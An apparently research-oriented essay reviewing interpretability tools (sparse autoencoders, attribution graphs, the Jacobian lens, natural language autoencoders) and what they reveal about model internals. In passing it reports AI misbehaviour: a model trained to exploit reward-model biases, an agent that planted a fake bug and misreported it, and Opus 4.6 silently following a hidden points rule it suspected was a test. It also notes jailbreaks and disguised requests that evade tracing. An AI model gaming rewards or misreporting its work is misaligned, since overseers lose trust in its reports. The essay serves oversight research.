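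People also mislabel features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found human labels generally more reliable than automatic ones, but when they studied how a model adds, they labeled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it meant "6 + 9". They caught the mistake because they could check the feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Features for refusal can't be checked this way because nobody can list every request a model might refuse, and the team expects worse mistakes with features that represent shades of refusal.

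A feature may also be narrower than its label. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and looked for a "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and the features became more specific as the dictionary grew. A general feature can also fail to activate on examples that have their own specific features. For example, a feature for US cities might not activate for New York and Los Angeles because each has its own feature. Barez and colleagues also list dead features, duplicates and differences between training runs as known faults.

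These problems matter more because researchers can't reliably tell a good dictionary from a bad one. The most common measure, how well a dictionary rebuilds activations, is a poor guide. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from features they had chosen. Three of four leading types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Real activations may be easier or harder to split into features than artificial ones, but nobody can check because the true features of real models are unknown.

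### A practical test at DeepMind

Without that list, researchers can still test whether the features are useful. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported a test on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. The task was to detect users who wanted help with something harmful. The prompts included harmful requests with jailbreaks attached and harmless ones that looked dangerous, such as one asking how many words a harmful request contained.

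They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training prompts. A probe that used the whole activation could fit accidental patterns in the training prompts. They expected a probe limited to a few meaningful features to avoid this and do better on unfamiliar prompts.

A simple probe on the whole activation generalized better than a probe on the autoencoder's features. The simple probe had an AUC of 1.0 in training and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single feature could separate even the training prompts. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the simple probe on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap between the two probes.

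Part of the problem is that the autoencoder discards relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a simple probe on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations instead of the originals, the probe's AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Testing only on familiar prompts would have missed most of the loss.

They offer several other explanations that they can't tell apart with their data. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionary may be missing some concepts it needs. The dictionary could also contain features for the accidental patterns, in which case limiting a probe to a few features wouldn't keep those patterns out.

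This test was one reason the team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Another was that other groups had reported disappointing results when they used the features to steer models or remove knowledge from them. Smith and colleagues still thought autoencoders had some uses, but doubted that a little more work would make models easy to interpret.

### Detecting known concepts and discovering new ones

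Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied that the test could not show whether the features were any good. Even if an autoencoder split activations perfectly into concepts people understand, a probe limited to a few of those concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. Another commenter pointed out that Smith and colleagues had started from a human concept, harmful intent, and looked for it in the model. The model may use a slightly different concept, and a good autoencoder should find the model's version. The commenter suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse.

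I find the commenter's objection hard to dismiss, since premise 3 is about the model's concepts and not those of the people who label the data. But the objection doesn't make the autoencoder a better detector, so a company that wants to catch harmful requests should still use the simple probe.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a 2025 position paper, argues that nearly all the negative results come from tasks in which the researcher already knows the concept, and that autoencoders should be more valuable when the researcher hopes to discover it. Smith and colleagues had one success of this kind. A feature for question marks was among those that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data, which probably helped the simple probe as well. But they also cite Kantamneni and colleagues, who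 found similar flaws by reading the texts on which an ordinary probe was most active.

Marks attributes only about 35% of the value of interpretability to such surprises. He sees more value in cases where no data can isolate the thought in question, such as distinguishing a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what a person would believe. His group had used autoencoder features to remove the influence of gender from a classifier without any examples labelled by gender. Other researchers later got good results on the same task just by deleting gendered words, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

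### From features to a graph

A list of active features doesn't show which of them caused the answer. To find that out, researchers have to trace features through the MLPs, whose nonlinear functions make it hard to tell how much any one input contributed. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing an MLP with an approximation built from sparse features. It learns to predict what the MLP adds to the residual stream, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct the activation it is given.

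Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their method has six steps:

1. Train the transcoder to minimise the squared error in the MLP outputs, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs and keep the original attention layers. The result is the replacement model.
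3. Adjust the replacement model to one prompt. At each layer and token, add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as an "error node". Hold the attention patterns and the rescaling steps at the values they had in the original run. The output now matches the original exactly.
4. Calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. With attention and rescaling held fixed, this is the feature's strength multiplied by a weight. These contributions are the connections of an attribution graph, which runs from the prompt's tokens to the predicted word.
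5. Remove the nodes that matter least, and group features with related meanings by hand.
6. Change the features in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph.

Suppose a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on a "Texas" feature, so it contributes 2. A "state" feature contributes 0.5 and an error node contributes 1. The total input to "Texas" is 3.5, of which 57% comes from "Dallas" and 29% comes from the error node and is unexplained.

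Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the graph's nodes, and the graph then explains about a fifth less of the model's behaviour. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and a trained person needs an hour or two to understand it in outline.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In one example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

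The graph contains both routes. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital. Both groups then activate features for saying "Austin". The "Dallas" features also connect directly to the "Austin" features.

All this describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues altered the same features in the original model. They had finalized the features' labels and groups before doing so.

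| Change to the original model | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens, but "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives words that aren't capitals |
| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

They took the California features from a second prompt, which asked about the state containing Oakland. This swap is the best evidence of the four. Suppressing features might change an answer just by damaging the computation, but damage alone would be very unlikely to produce California's capital.

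We can therefore say that, on this prompt, the model represented Texas and used that representation to reach "Austin". This supports three of the four meanings of "the model is thinking X": researchers can decode Texas from the activations, the model uses it, and it is a step in the model's reasoning. The graph has no label for the fourth, which is whether the model treats "Dallas is in Texas" as true. That hardly matters here, but it would matter for a claim like "the refund was never sent".

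The graph also doesn't show that the model always finds capitals this way, or that it needed the Texas step, given the shortcut. The label "Texas" is itself a simplification, because one of the features in that group responds to law and government in Texas, which has little to do with the question.

A graph can also correct a conclusion drawn from a list of active features. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to seek high scores from reward models, the systems that score answers during training. These reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, most of the push towards that answer came from ordinary recipe features, as though training had made chocolate a habit. Features for the biases of reward models were also active, and on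 their own would suggest that the model was trying to raise its score. Suppressing these bias features changed the answer to "vegetables", so they still mattered.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

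How often the replacement model agrees with the original depends heavily on the test. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement built with Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder gave the same next token 50% of the time. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded easy cases. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but on a narrow set of prompts.

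Agreement on the next token doesn't directly affect a graph, because the error nodes make up the difference, but they leave more of the graph unexplained. The transcoder's reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, features and tokens supplied 80% of the input to the important nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt along paths with no error nodes.

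Errors can also be concentrated where they do the most harm. In a test by Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software written in scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request. People who want to misuse a model have good reason to disguise their requests this way.

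Another gap is that the method doesn't explain attention patterns. It holds them fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. When Haiku had to pick the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph showed that it answered "B" because it had attended to option B, but didn't show how it knew that 1945 was correct. In July 2025, Anthropic added a method that explains attention patterns through pairs of features, which at least partly fills this gap.

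The graphs also show only active features, although an inactive feature can matter just as much. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. To explain why Haiku made up an answer, a researcher has to work out why those features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and an invented person, Michael Batkin, but they had to suspect that such features existed before they could look for them.

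Finally, the replacement model may get the same result as the original model through a different computation. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the adjusted replacement model and in the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, identifies one cause. In a toy model whose true computation was known, the transcoder rewrote a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this because it uses fewer features.

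This fault would tend to hide a step like "Texas" rather than invent one, so it casts more doubt on the shortcut from Dallas to Austin than on the longer route. A graph with no intermediate step is therefore poor evidence that the model didn't take one. Lindsey and colleagues think there is a very significant chance that their method would miss the computation that matters for safety, so finding nothing wrong should lower suspicion of a model only slightly.

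### Training models that are easier to read

Some of this mess comes from the models themselves, because features that are never active together can still have large connections between them through the residual stream they share. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent this by training small models on Python code with almost every weight held at zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

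They then looked for the smallest part of each model that could do each of 20 simple tasks, holding everything else at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In an early layer, one neuron is active for either kind of mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers in, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where it makes the matching mark more likely. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. It does the task almost perfectly by itself, and removing circuits like it from the models badly damages performance.

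Gao and colleagues concluded from another circuit that one model counted how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An explanation that was merely plausible would probably not have led to such a precise prediction of a new failure.

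Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match leading models. The researchers have tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. They acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description fits, which is the objection Hendrycks and Hiscott raised to premise 3.

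### Results from 2026

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the smaller circuits but found that the search for them can produce circuits the model doesn't use. One test used a nonsense task, predicting "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after a sentence about a boy. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. A real task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes.

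In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit could succeed on these by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The model must have done something like matching the first name, because it was also right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. Many of the circuits used the other rule and failed on those sentences. Drori blames the search, not the sparse training. Drori also switched parts off completely, whereas Gao and colleagues had held them at their averages, and this may have made the problem worse.

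Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, used a stricter check on single weights. A language model described when a weight mattered, and the researchers then switched the weight off everywhere the description didn't apply. The description passed if this kept at least 75% of the weight's benefit on new text, and if the reverse, switching the weight off only where the description applied, kept no more than 25%. About 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model had descriptions that passed, as did 10% in a sparse model trained on children's stories, compared with 1.5% in an ordinary model trained on the same stories. That is a large improvement, but most of the nonzero weights in even the most readable models still have no description that passes.

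Researchers may also need a learned dictionary less often than they thought. Arora and colleagues found that describing a computation takes no more MLP neurons than sparse autoencoder features. They trace circuits through the neurons directly, which avoids the errors a replacement model introduces. Ameisen and colleagues, however, found that transcoder features did much better than neurons on their measures, though they counted a neuron only when its activity passed a threshold.

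Anthropic continues to work on features. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) for May reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing the feature will change behaviour, which could help researchers pick out the features the model uses. The June issue (2026) described autoencoders that work on averages over a whole turn of a conversation. In the December update on the team's priorities, however, Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable.

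## Translating internal states into words

Researchers can also build a tool that puts what an activation represents into words without splitting the activation into features. Such a tool could satisfy premise 3 without explaining the computation, much as a person can translate a sentence without being able to state the rules of its grammar. The simplest of these tools list single words, and newer ones write several sentences.

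### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

A model normally uses its unembedding to score words only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the unembedding to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. This works fairly well near the end of the model. In earlier layers it often gives nonsense, because a direction that stands for a concept in one layer may not stand for it in another.

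The Jacobian lens corrects for this. Anthropic's researchers introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They calculate how the final activations would change if each number in an earlier activation changed slightly. They include the final activations at later tokens, so the calculation also covers words the model might say further on. For one prompt, the result is a table of numbers called a Jacobian. Averaging these tables over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text gives a single table, J, for each layer. To read an activation h, the researchers calculate:

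lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

Multiplying the activation h by J estimates what h would contribute at the last layer. The result then goes through the model's own rescaling (norm), unembedding (W_U) and softmax. Leaving out J gives the logit lens.

The averaging matters because one activation can lead to different words in different contexts. Suppose we push an activation slightly towards "spider" in three contexts and record how much the scores of three words rise, now or later in the text:

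| What the text is about | "spider" | "eight" | "web" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an animal | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Counting its legs | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Describing its home | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

"Eight" ranks first in the second context because the model is about to output it, but "spider" ranks first when the scores are averaged over all three contexts. With more contexts, the averages for "eight" and "web" would probably shrink, since few texts contain questions about legs or webs. The average therefore identifies the word that the activation generally makes the model more likely to output, regardless of how the model is using the concept at the moment.

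An older method, the tuned lens, also learns a conversion for each layer, but researchers train it to predict the model's final output. When a prompt requires an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens's output tends to show the answer instead of that step. Although it predicts the final output well, it is therefore a poor guide to what the model represents before reaching the answer.

The Jacobian lens also gives each word its own direction at every layer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, a 2026 paper that uses the lens, points out that a very small step in this direction raises the word's score more, on average, than a step of the same size in any other direction. Researchers can therefore use the same direction to read a concept and to alter it.

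### Swapping unspoken words

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens listed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how strongly the activations pointed towards "spider" and towards "ant", swapped the two strengths and changed nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

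They repeated this on 50 prompts with a known intermediate step. The swap produced the expected new answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, such as "8" for "6". The model therefore seems to have represented the animal before it worked out the number. The "spider" direction might instead have already contained some "8", so that swapping it changed the answer directly, but then both kinds of swap should have worked at the same depth.

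The lens also shows intermediate results in longer calculations. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it ranked 21 highest at first, then 42 after about another 8% of the model's layers, and finally 49.

The lens can also pick up plans. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", it listed "fight", and the model wrote a second line that ended "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the second line ended "morning light". The swap changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, which is hard to explain if it only made the model more likely to say "light".

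Some of the words the lens lists are assessments of what the model is reading. A user wrote that all their pain was gone after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. Before the model finished reading the message, the lens listed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When the dose was 1,000 mg, it listed "safe" and "safely". For an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic had not yet trained to be an assistant, the lens listed "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

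### A small workspace

The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of an activation that a few of these word directions can account for. It explains at most 10% of the variation in activations, and about 25 directions are active at a typical token. That count overstates the number of separate ideas, since many of the words are near-synonyms. When the model read a list of unrelated words, its J-space held only about six of them at any one time across all the layers, and one or two in any single layer.

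To test whether this small part has a special role, the researchers derived a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging the activations from prompts that implied the concept in different ways. They then split each direction into its J-space part and the remainder. On 90 prompts, swapping only the J-space part changed the answer as expected 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder, which was much larger, did so 28% of the time, or 6% when the researchers also stopped the change from spreading back into the J-space.

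The idea of a workspace comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, plus a small shared store that all of them can read. People can report what is in the store and reason with it, while everything else goes on without their awareness. If a language model's J-space is a similar store, the model should use it for reports and deliberate reasoning but not for routine work.

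An experiment on Spanish passages fits this prediction. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When they asked the model what language the passage was in, it said French. When they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect an inserted French sentence. An explainer from Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes these as two routes by which the model uses the same fact.

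The model can also move information into the J-space when a task calls for it. Language models track how many characters are in a line and use the count to decide where to start a new one. While the model was continuing a passage with lines of 46 characters, the lens listed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't change where the lines broke. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the lens listed numbers, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for only the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S, although the model never wrote a number.

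### What survives without it

The researchers also suppressed the J-space more generally. At each token, they removed the ten strongest word directions over a range of layers. They kept the directions for any word the model was about to say, so that they wouldn't simply stop it from giving its answer.

Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently. Even when the researchers did this over the widest range of layers, the model was about as good as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a review was positive, recognising ungrammatical sentences and finding an answer in a given text. It did much worse at analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher, scoring well below an unaltered Haiku 4.5. On questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, its accuracy fell to almost zero.

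Anthropic overstates this in its summary for the public when it says that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". Claude could still do multiple-choice exams, which many people would count as a higher-order task, and the researchers admit that they can't predict whether a given task will need the J-space.

The model's performance on school maths problems suffered much less when it could write out a chain of thought than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the text held the intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have held.

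A final test was based on the idea that a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say. If so, training it to say different things should change how it reasons, even when it doesn't say them. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 during unfinished tasks with questions such as what the most honest thing to do would be, and trained it only on its replies. They then gave it 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted a fake one, and asked for a progress report without the interrupting question. On a scale from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting it as real), the training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection raised it back to 0.22. On a second test, of hidden instructions to deceive users, removing such directions undid only part of the improvement.

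Together, these experiments are strong evidence for premise 3 in some cases. Researchers can decode "spider" from the activations, and the model uses it as a step towards its answer. The lens was designed to find words that a model is disposed to say, so it isn't surprising that those words affect what the model reports. It is more surprising that the model's silent reasoning also depends on them.

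### What a list of words leaves out

The lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it can name only concepts that have a single-token name. "Prompt injection", a trick in which someone hides instructions in a text the model will read, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a person has to realise that the two belong together. The lens may miss other concepts altogether, and the researchers suspect that this explains some of their failures. When they applied 16 questions to countries, months, animals and numbers, and swapped one item for another, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely registered before the swap, especially numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them inside it in directions that don't match the number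 words.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens's output is mostly noise. The model may not have formed reportable concepts yet, or it may have formed some that the lens can't read. At every layer, at least 90% of the variation in activations lies outside the J-space, and a behaviour that training has made automatic might never pass through it. Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to comment on the paper, agrees in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that the model doesn't always use this space and that the lens captures it imperfectly. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the workspace in the brain, call the finding a landmark but stress that a model lacks a body, a lasting memory of events and the self-sustaining activity of a brain (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations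 Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

The lens produces words without grammar, which may be its most serious limit for someone investigating a refund assistant. If it lists "refund", "delay" and "hide", the assistant might be planning to hide the delay, reminding itself not to, or suspecting that the customer is hiding something. Chalmers described this gap between concepts and propositions, and closing it requires a tool that can write sentences.

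### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published such a tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The tool consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study.

The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text. It receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation, and the activation itself takes the place of one token's embedding in that prompt. It then writes four or five short passages. The second, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the text, without seeing the activation, and tries to rebuild the original list of numbers. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version:

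loss = average of ‖activation − reconstruction‖²

The design resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it uses English text instead of a list of feature strengths, so no one has to label features afterwards.

Training can't start from plain copies, because a verbalizer that has never seen an activation in place of a word writes nonsense. The researchers therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages that broke off at random points and asked it what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. Opus saw only the text, so the summaries are one model's guesses about what another might be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and that this must introduce biases of an unknown kind.

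The main training uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. The verbalizer describes an activation, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from the description, and the verbalizer gets a higher reward for a closer match. The reconstructor also learns from these descriptions to rebuild activations more accurately. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned from the summaries.

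The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

For example, if always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the two models reduce it to 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. The summaries alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

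An FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean the text contains 70% of what the model is thinking. The work on the J-space suggests that the part of an activation that matters most for deliberate reasoning makes up less than 10% of its variation. If so, a description could in principle score 0.8 and leave that part out completely.

The tool also takes a lot of compute. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to use on every token of a transcript much longer than 10,000 tokens. The Jacobian lens needs only one multiplication per layer, plus the unembedding.

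### Nothing in the training rewards truth

The verbalizer's reward depends only on whether the reconstructor can recover the activation from the text. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "a storm is coming" whenever an activation represented a late refund, and "a recipe for soup" whenever it represented a forgotten password. The reconstructor could learn this code and recover the activations very accurately, although every description would be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general point that a good reconstruction shows the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but the text can still be wrong about what the activation does.

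Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't require the text to be readable or even related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs without the initial summaries, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) observes that people still judge these tools mainly by their reconstruction score.

The published versions don't seem to rely on a code hidden in the wording. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly. But these tests can't rule out false descriptions. If the verbalizer used "a storm is coming" to stand for a late refund, the French translation would identify the refund just as well. The main reason to expect some truth in the descriptions is that the verbalizer starts out writing sensible summaries,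 and describing a refund as a refund is probably the easiest way for it to improve. Even so, the descriptions include confabulations, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the text.

More training doesn't necessarily help. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, followed several versions of the tool for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Every ability they measured improved during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to mention how the model was solving a maths problem or to reveal when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer has limited space and may drop information useful to an investigator in favour of details that help the reconstructor.

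They also rewarded the verbalizer for claims that were clearly true and penalized it for claims that were clearly false, using another language model to check each description against the original text. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, so they did it only for the last 50 rounds. This made claims about the text much more accurate. They could not directly reward true claims about what the model was thinking, because the checker could not verify them.

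The original tool reads a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, so it can miss what the model represents in other layers. In another change, Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers and a blend of activations from earlier tokens. The new version did better on most of their tests, but it was no better at telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suspect that a single run's activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

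### Asking an activation a question

An activation oracle is a language model that takes an activation and a question about it, such as "Is the model aware that this is a test?", and writes an answer. Researchers train oracles on activations and questions whose answers they already know. For instance, if they have told a model to talk about quantum mechanics, they can ask the oracle what the model will talk about.

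Oracles are convenient when an investigator knows what to look for, since a natural language autoencoder may never mention the topic. But the question can influence the answer. If someone asks whether a refund assistant is hiding a delay, an oracle could answer yes because the question makes that plausible, regardless of what the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by about ten percentage points. When asked why a model had responded as it did to a request about getting past electronic locks, one of their oracles gave a confident but unrelated explanation about users choosing a memorable brand name.

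An autoencoder describes an internal state without being asked a question, so its description is stronger evidence when it mentions something unexpected. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions had referred to a Russian speaker well before the reply. Investigators would have had little reason to ask an oracle about a Russian speaker. The descriptions could still be wrong, but the investigators hadn't suggested the idea.

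Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles with some extra training, and these did better than an oracle trained from an ordinary copy of Opus 4.6. However, an oracle that had first learned to reproduce the text before each activation was often just as good and took less compute to train. Some of those oracles ignored the question and recited the preceding text.

### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

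The reconstructor turns text into activations, so researchers can edit a description and use the resulting activations to intervene in the original model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first did this with a poem. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme before writing the line that led to it, and Fraser-Taliente's team repeated the test on Opus 4.6. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model normally added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

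At the line break between the two, before the model had written any of the second line, the autoencoder's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited it so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other. This gave them a direction that stood for the edit, which they added to the model's activation at the line break:

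new activation = old activation + α × (length of old activation) × (direction of the edit)

The number α sets the strength. Using the difference has the advantage that errors common to both reconstructions cancel out.

With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One version ended "a ferocious mouse". But the researchers count only about half of the attempts as successes, and some lines were odd, such as one about a mouse "in a house of a cat". When they replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction instead of adding the difference, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan, so the Opus autoencoder may have been reading the wrong layer.

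The result supports the claim that the state at the line break affects the rhyme. It is weaker evidence of a plan than the change from "coming fight" to "morning light", because the edited description contained the word "mouse". Adding that word may simply have made the model more likely to output it at the first opportunity.

### Changing "reward" to "penalty"

A second experiment avoids that problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the instructions at the start of the conversation included a line of code that awarded points for even numbers. Without the code, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the points.

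The descriptions did mention them. According to the autoencoder, the model represented that even numbers earned a reward, suspected that it was being tested and was still considering both kinds of answer. The researchers edited the description at the last character of the code, changing "reward" to "penalty" so that "even is rewarded" became "even is penalized". They turned the edit into a direction as before, averaged it over five descriptions of the same activation, and added it at that character only. They repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions.

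The model now gave odd numbers much more often. An edit in a random direction had a smaller effect, and the model never failed to give a number, so the original edit hadn't just disrupted it. The edit also hadn't inserted the answer, because it changed only whether even numbers were good or bad. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured what the model believed about its situation before it chose a number.

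They also warn that the behaviour is fragile. Whether Opus 4.6 gives an even number depends on small details of the prompt, the number of points and rounding in the computation. The experiment doesn't seem to be reproducible through Anthropic's service for outside developers, so it is hard for anyone else to check.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the altered state influences the choice but doubt that this makes it a belief. The added direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may have reacted as it would to a new line in its instructions saying that even numbers lose points. The state could then be a record of the instructions or a leaning towards one kind of answer. Of the four meanings of "the model is thinking X", the experiment supports the one about use, but it doesn't settle whether the model treats the statement as true.

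The edit's success may also be better evidence about the reconstructor than about the verbalizer. The reconstructor can turn any text into an activation, including two sentences that a researcher wrote without looking inside the model. If the difference between "even is rewarded" and "even is penalized" steers the model equally well when a person wrote both sentences, then the edit's success is little evidence that the original description was accurate. Running that comparison would show how much the verbalizer's description contributed to the steering.

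## Checking a reading with and without a known answer

Premise 4 is that researchers can check whether a decoding is right. Checking is easiest when they already know the answer, for example because they planted a motive in the model, and hardest when the reading is about a belief nobody can observe. Researchers have tried both kinds of check on natural language autoencoders.

### An audit of a planted motive

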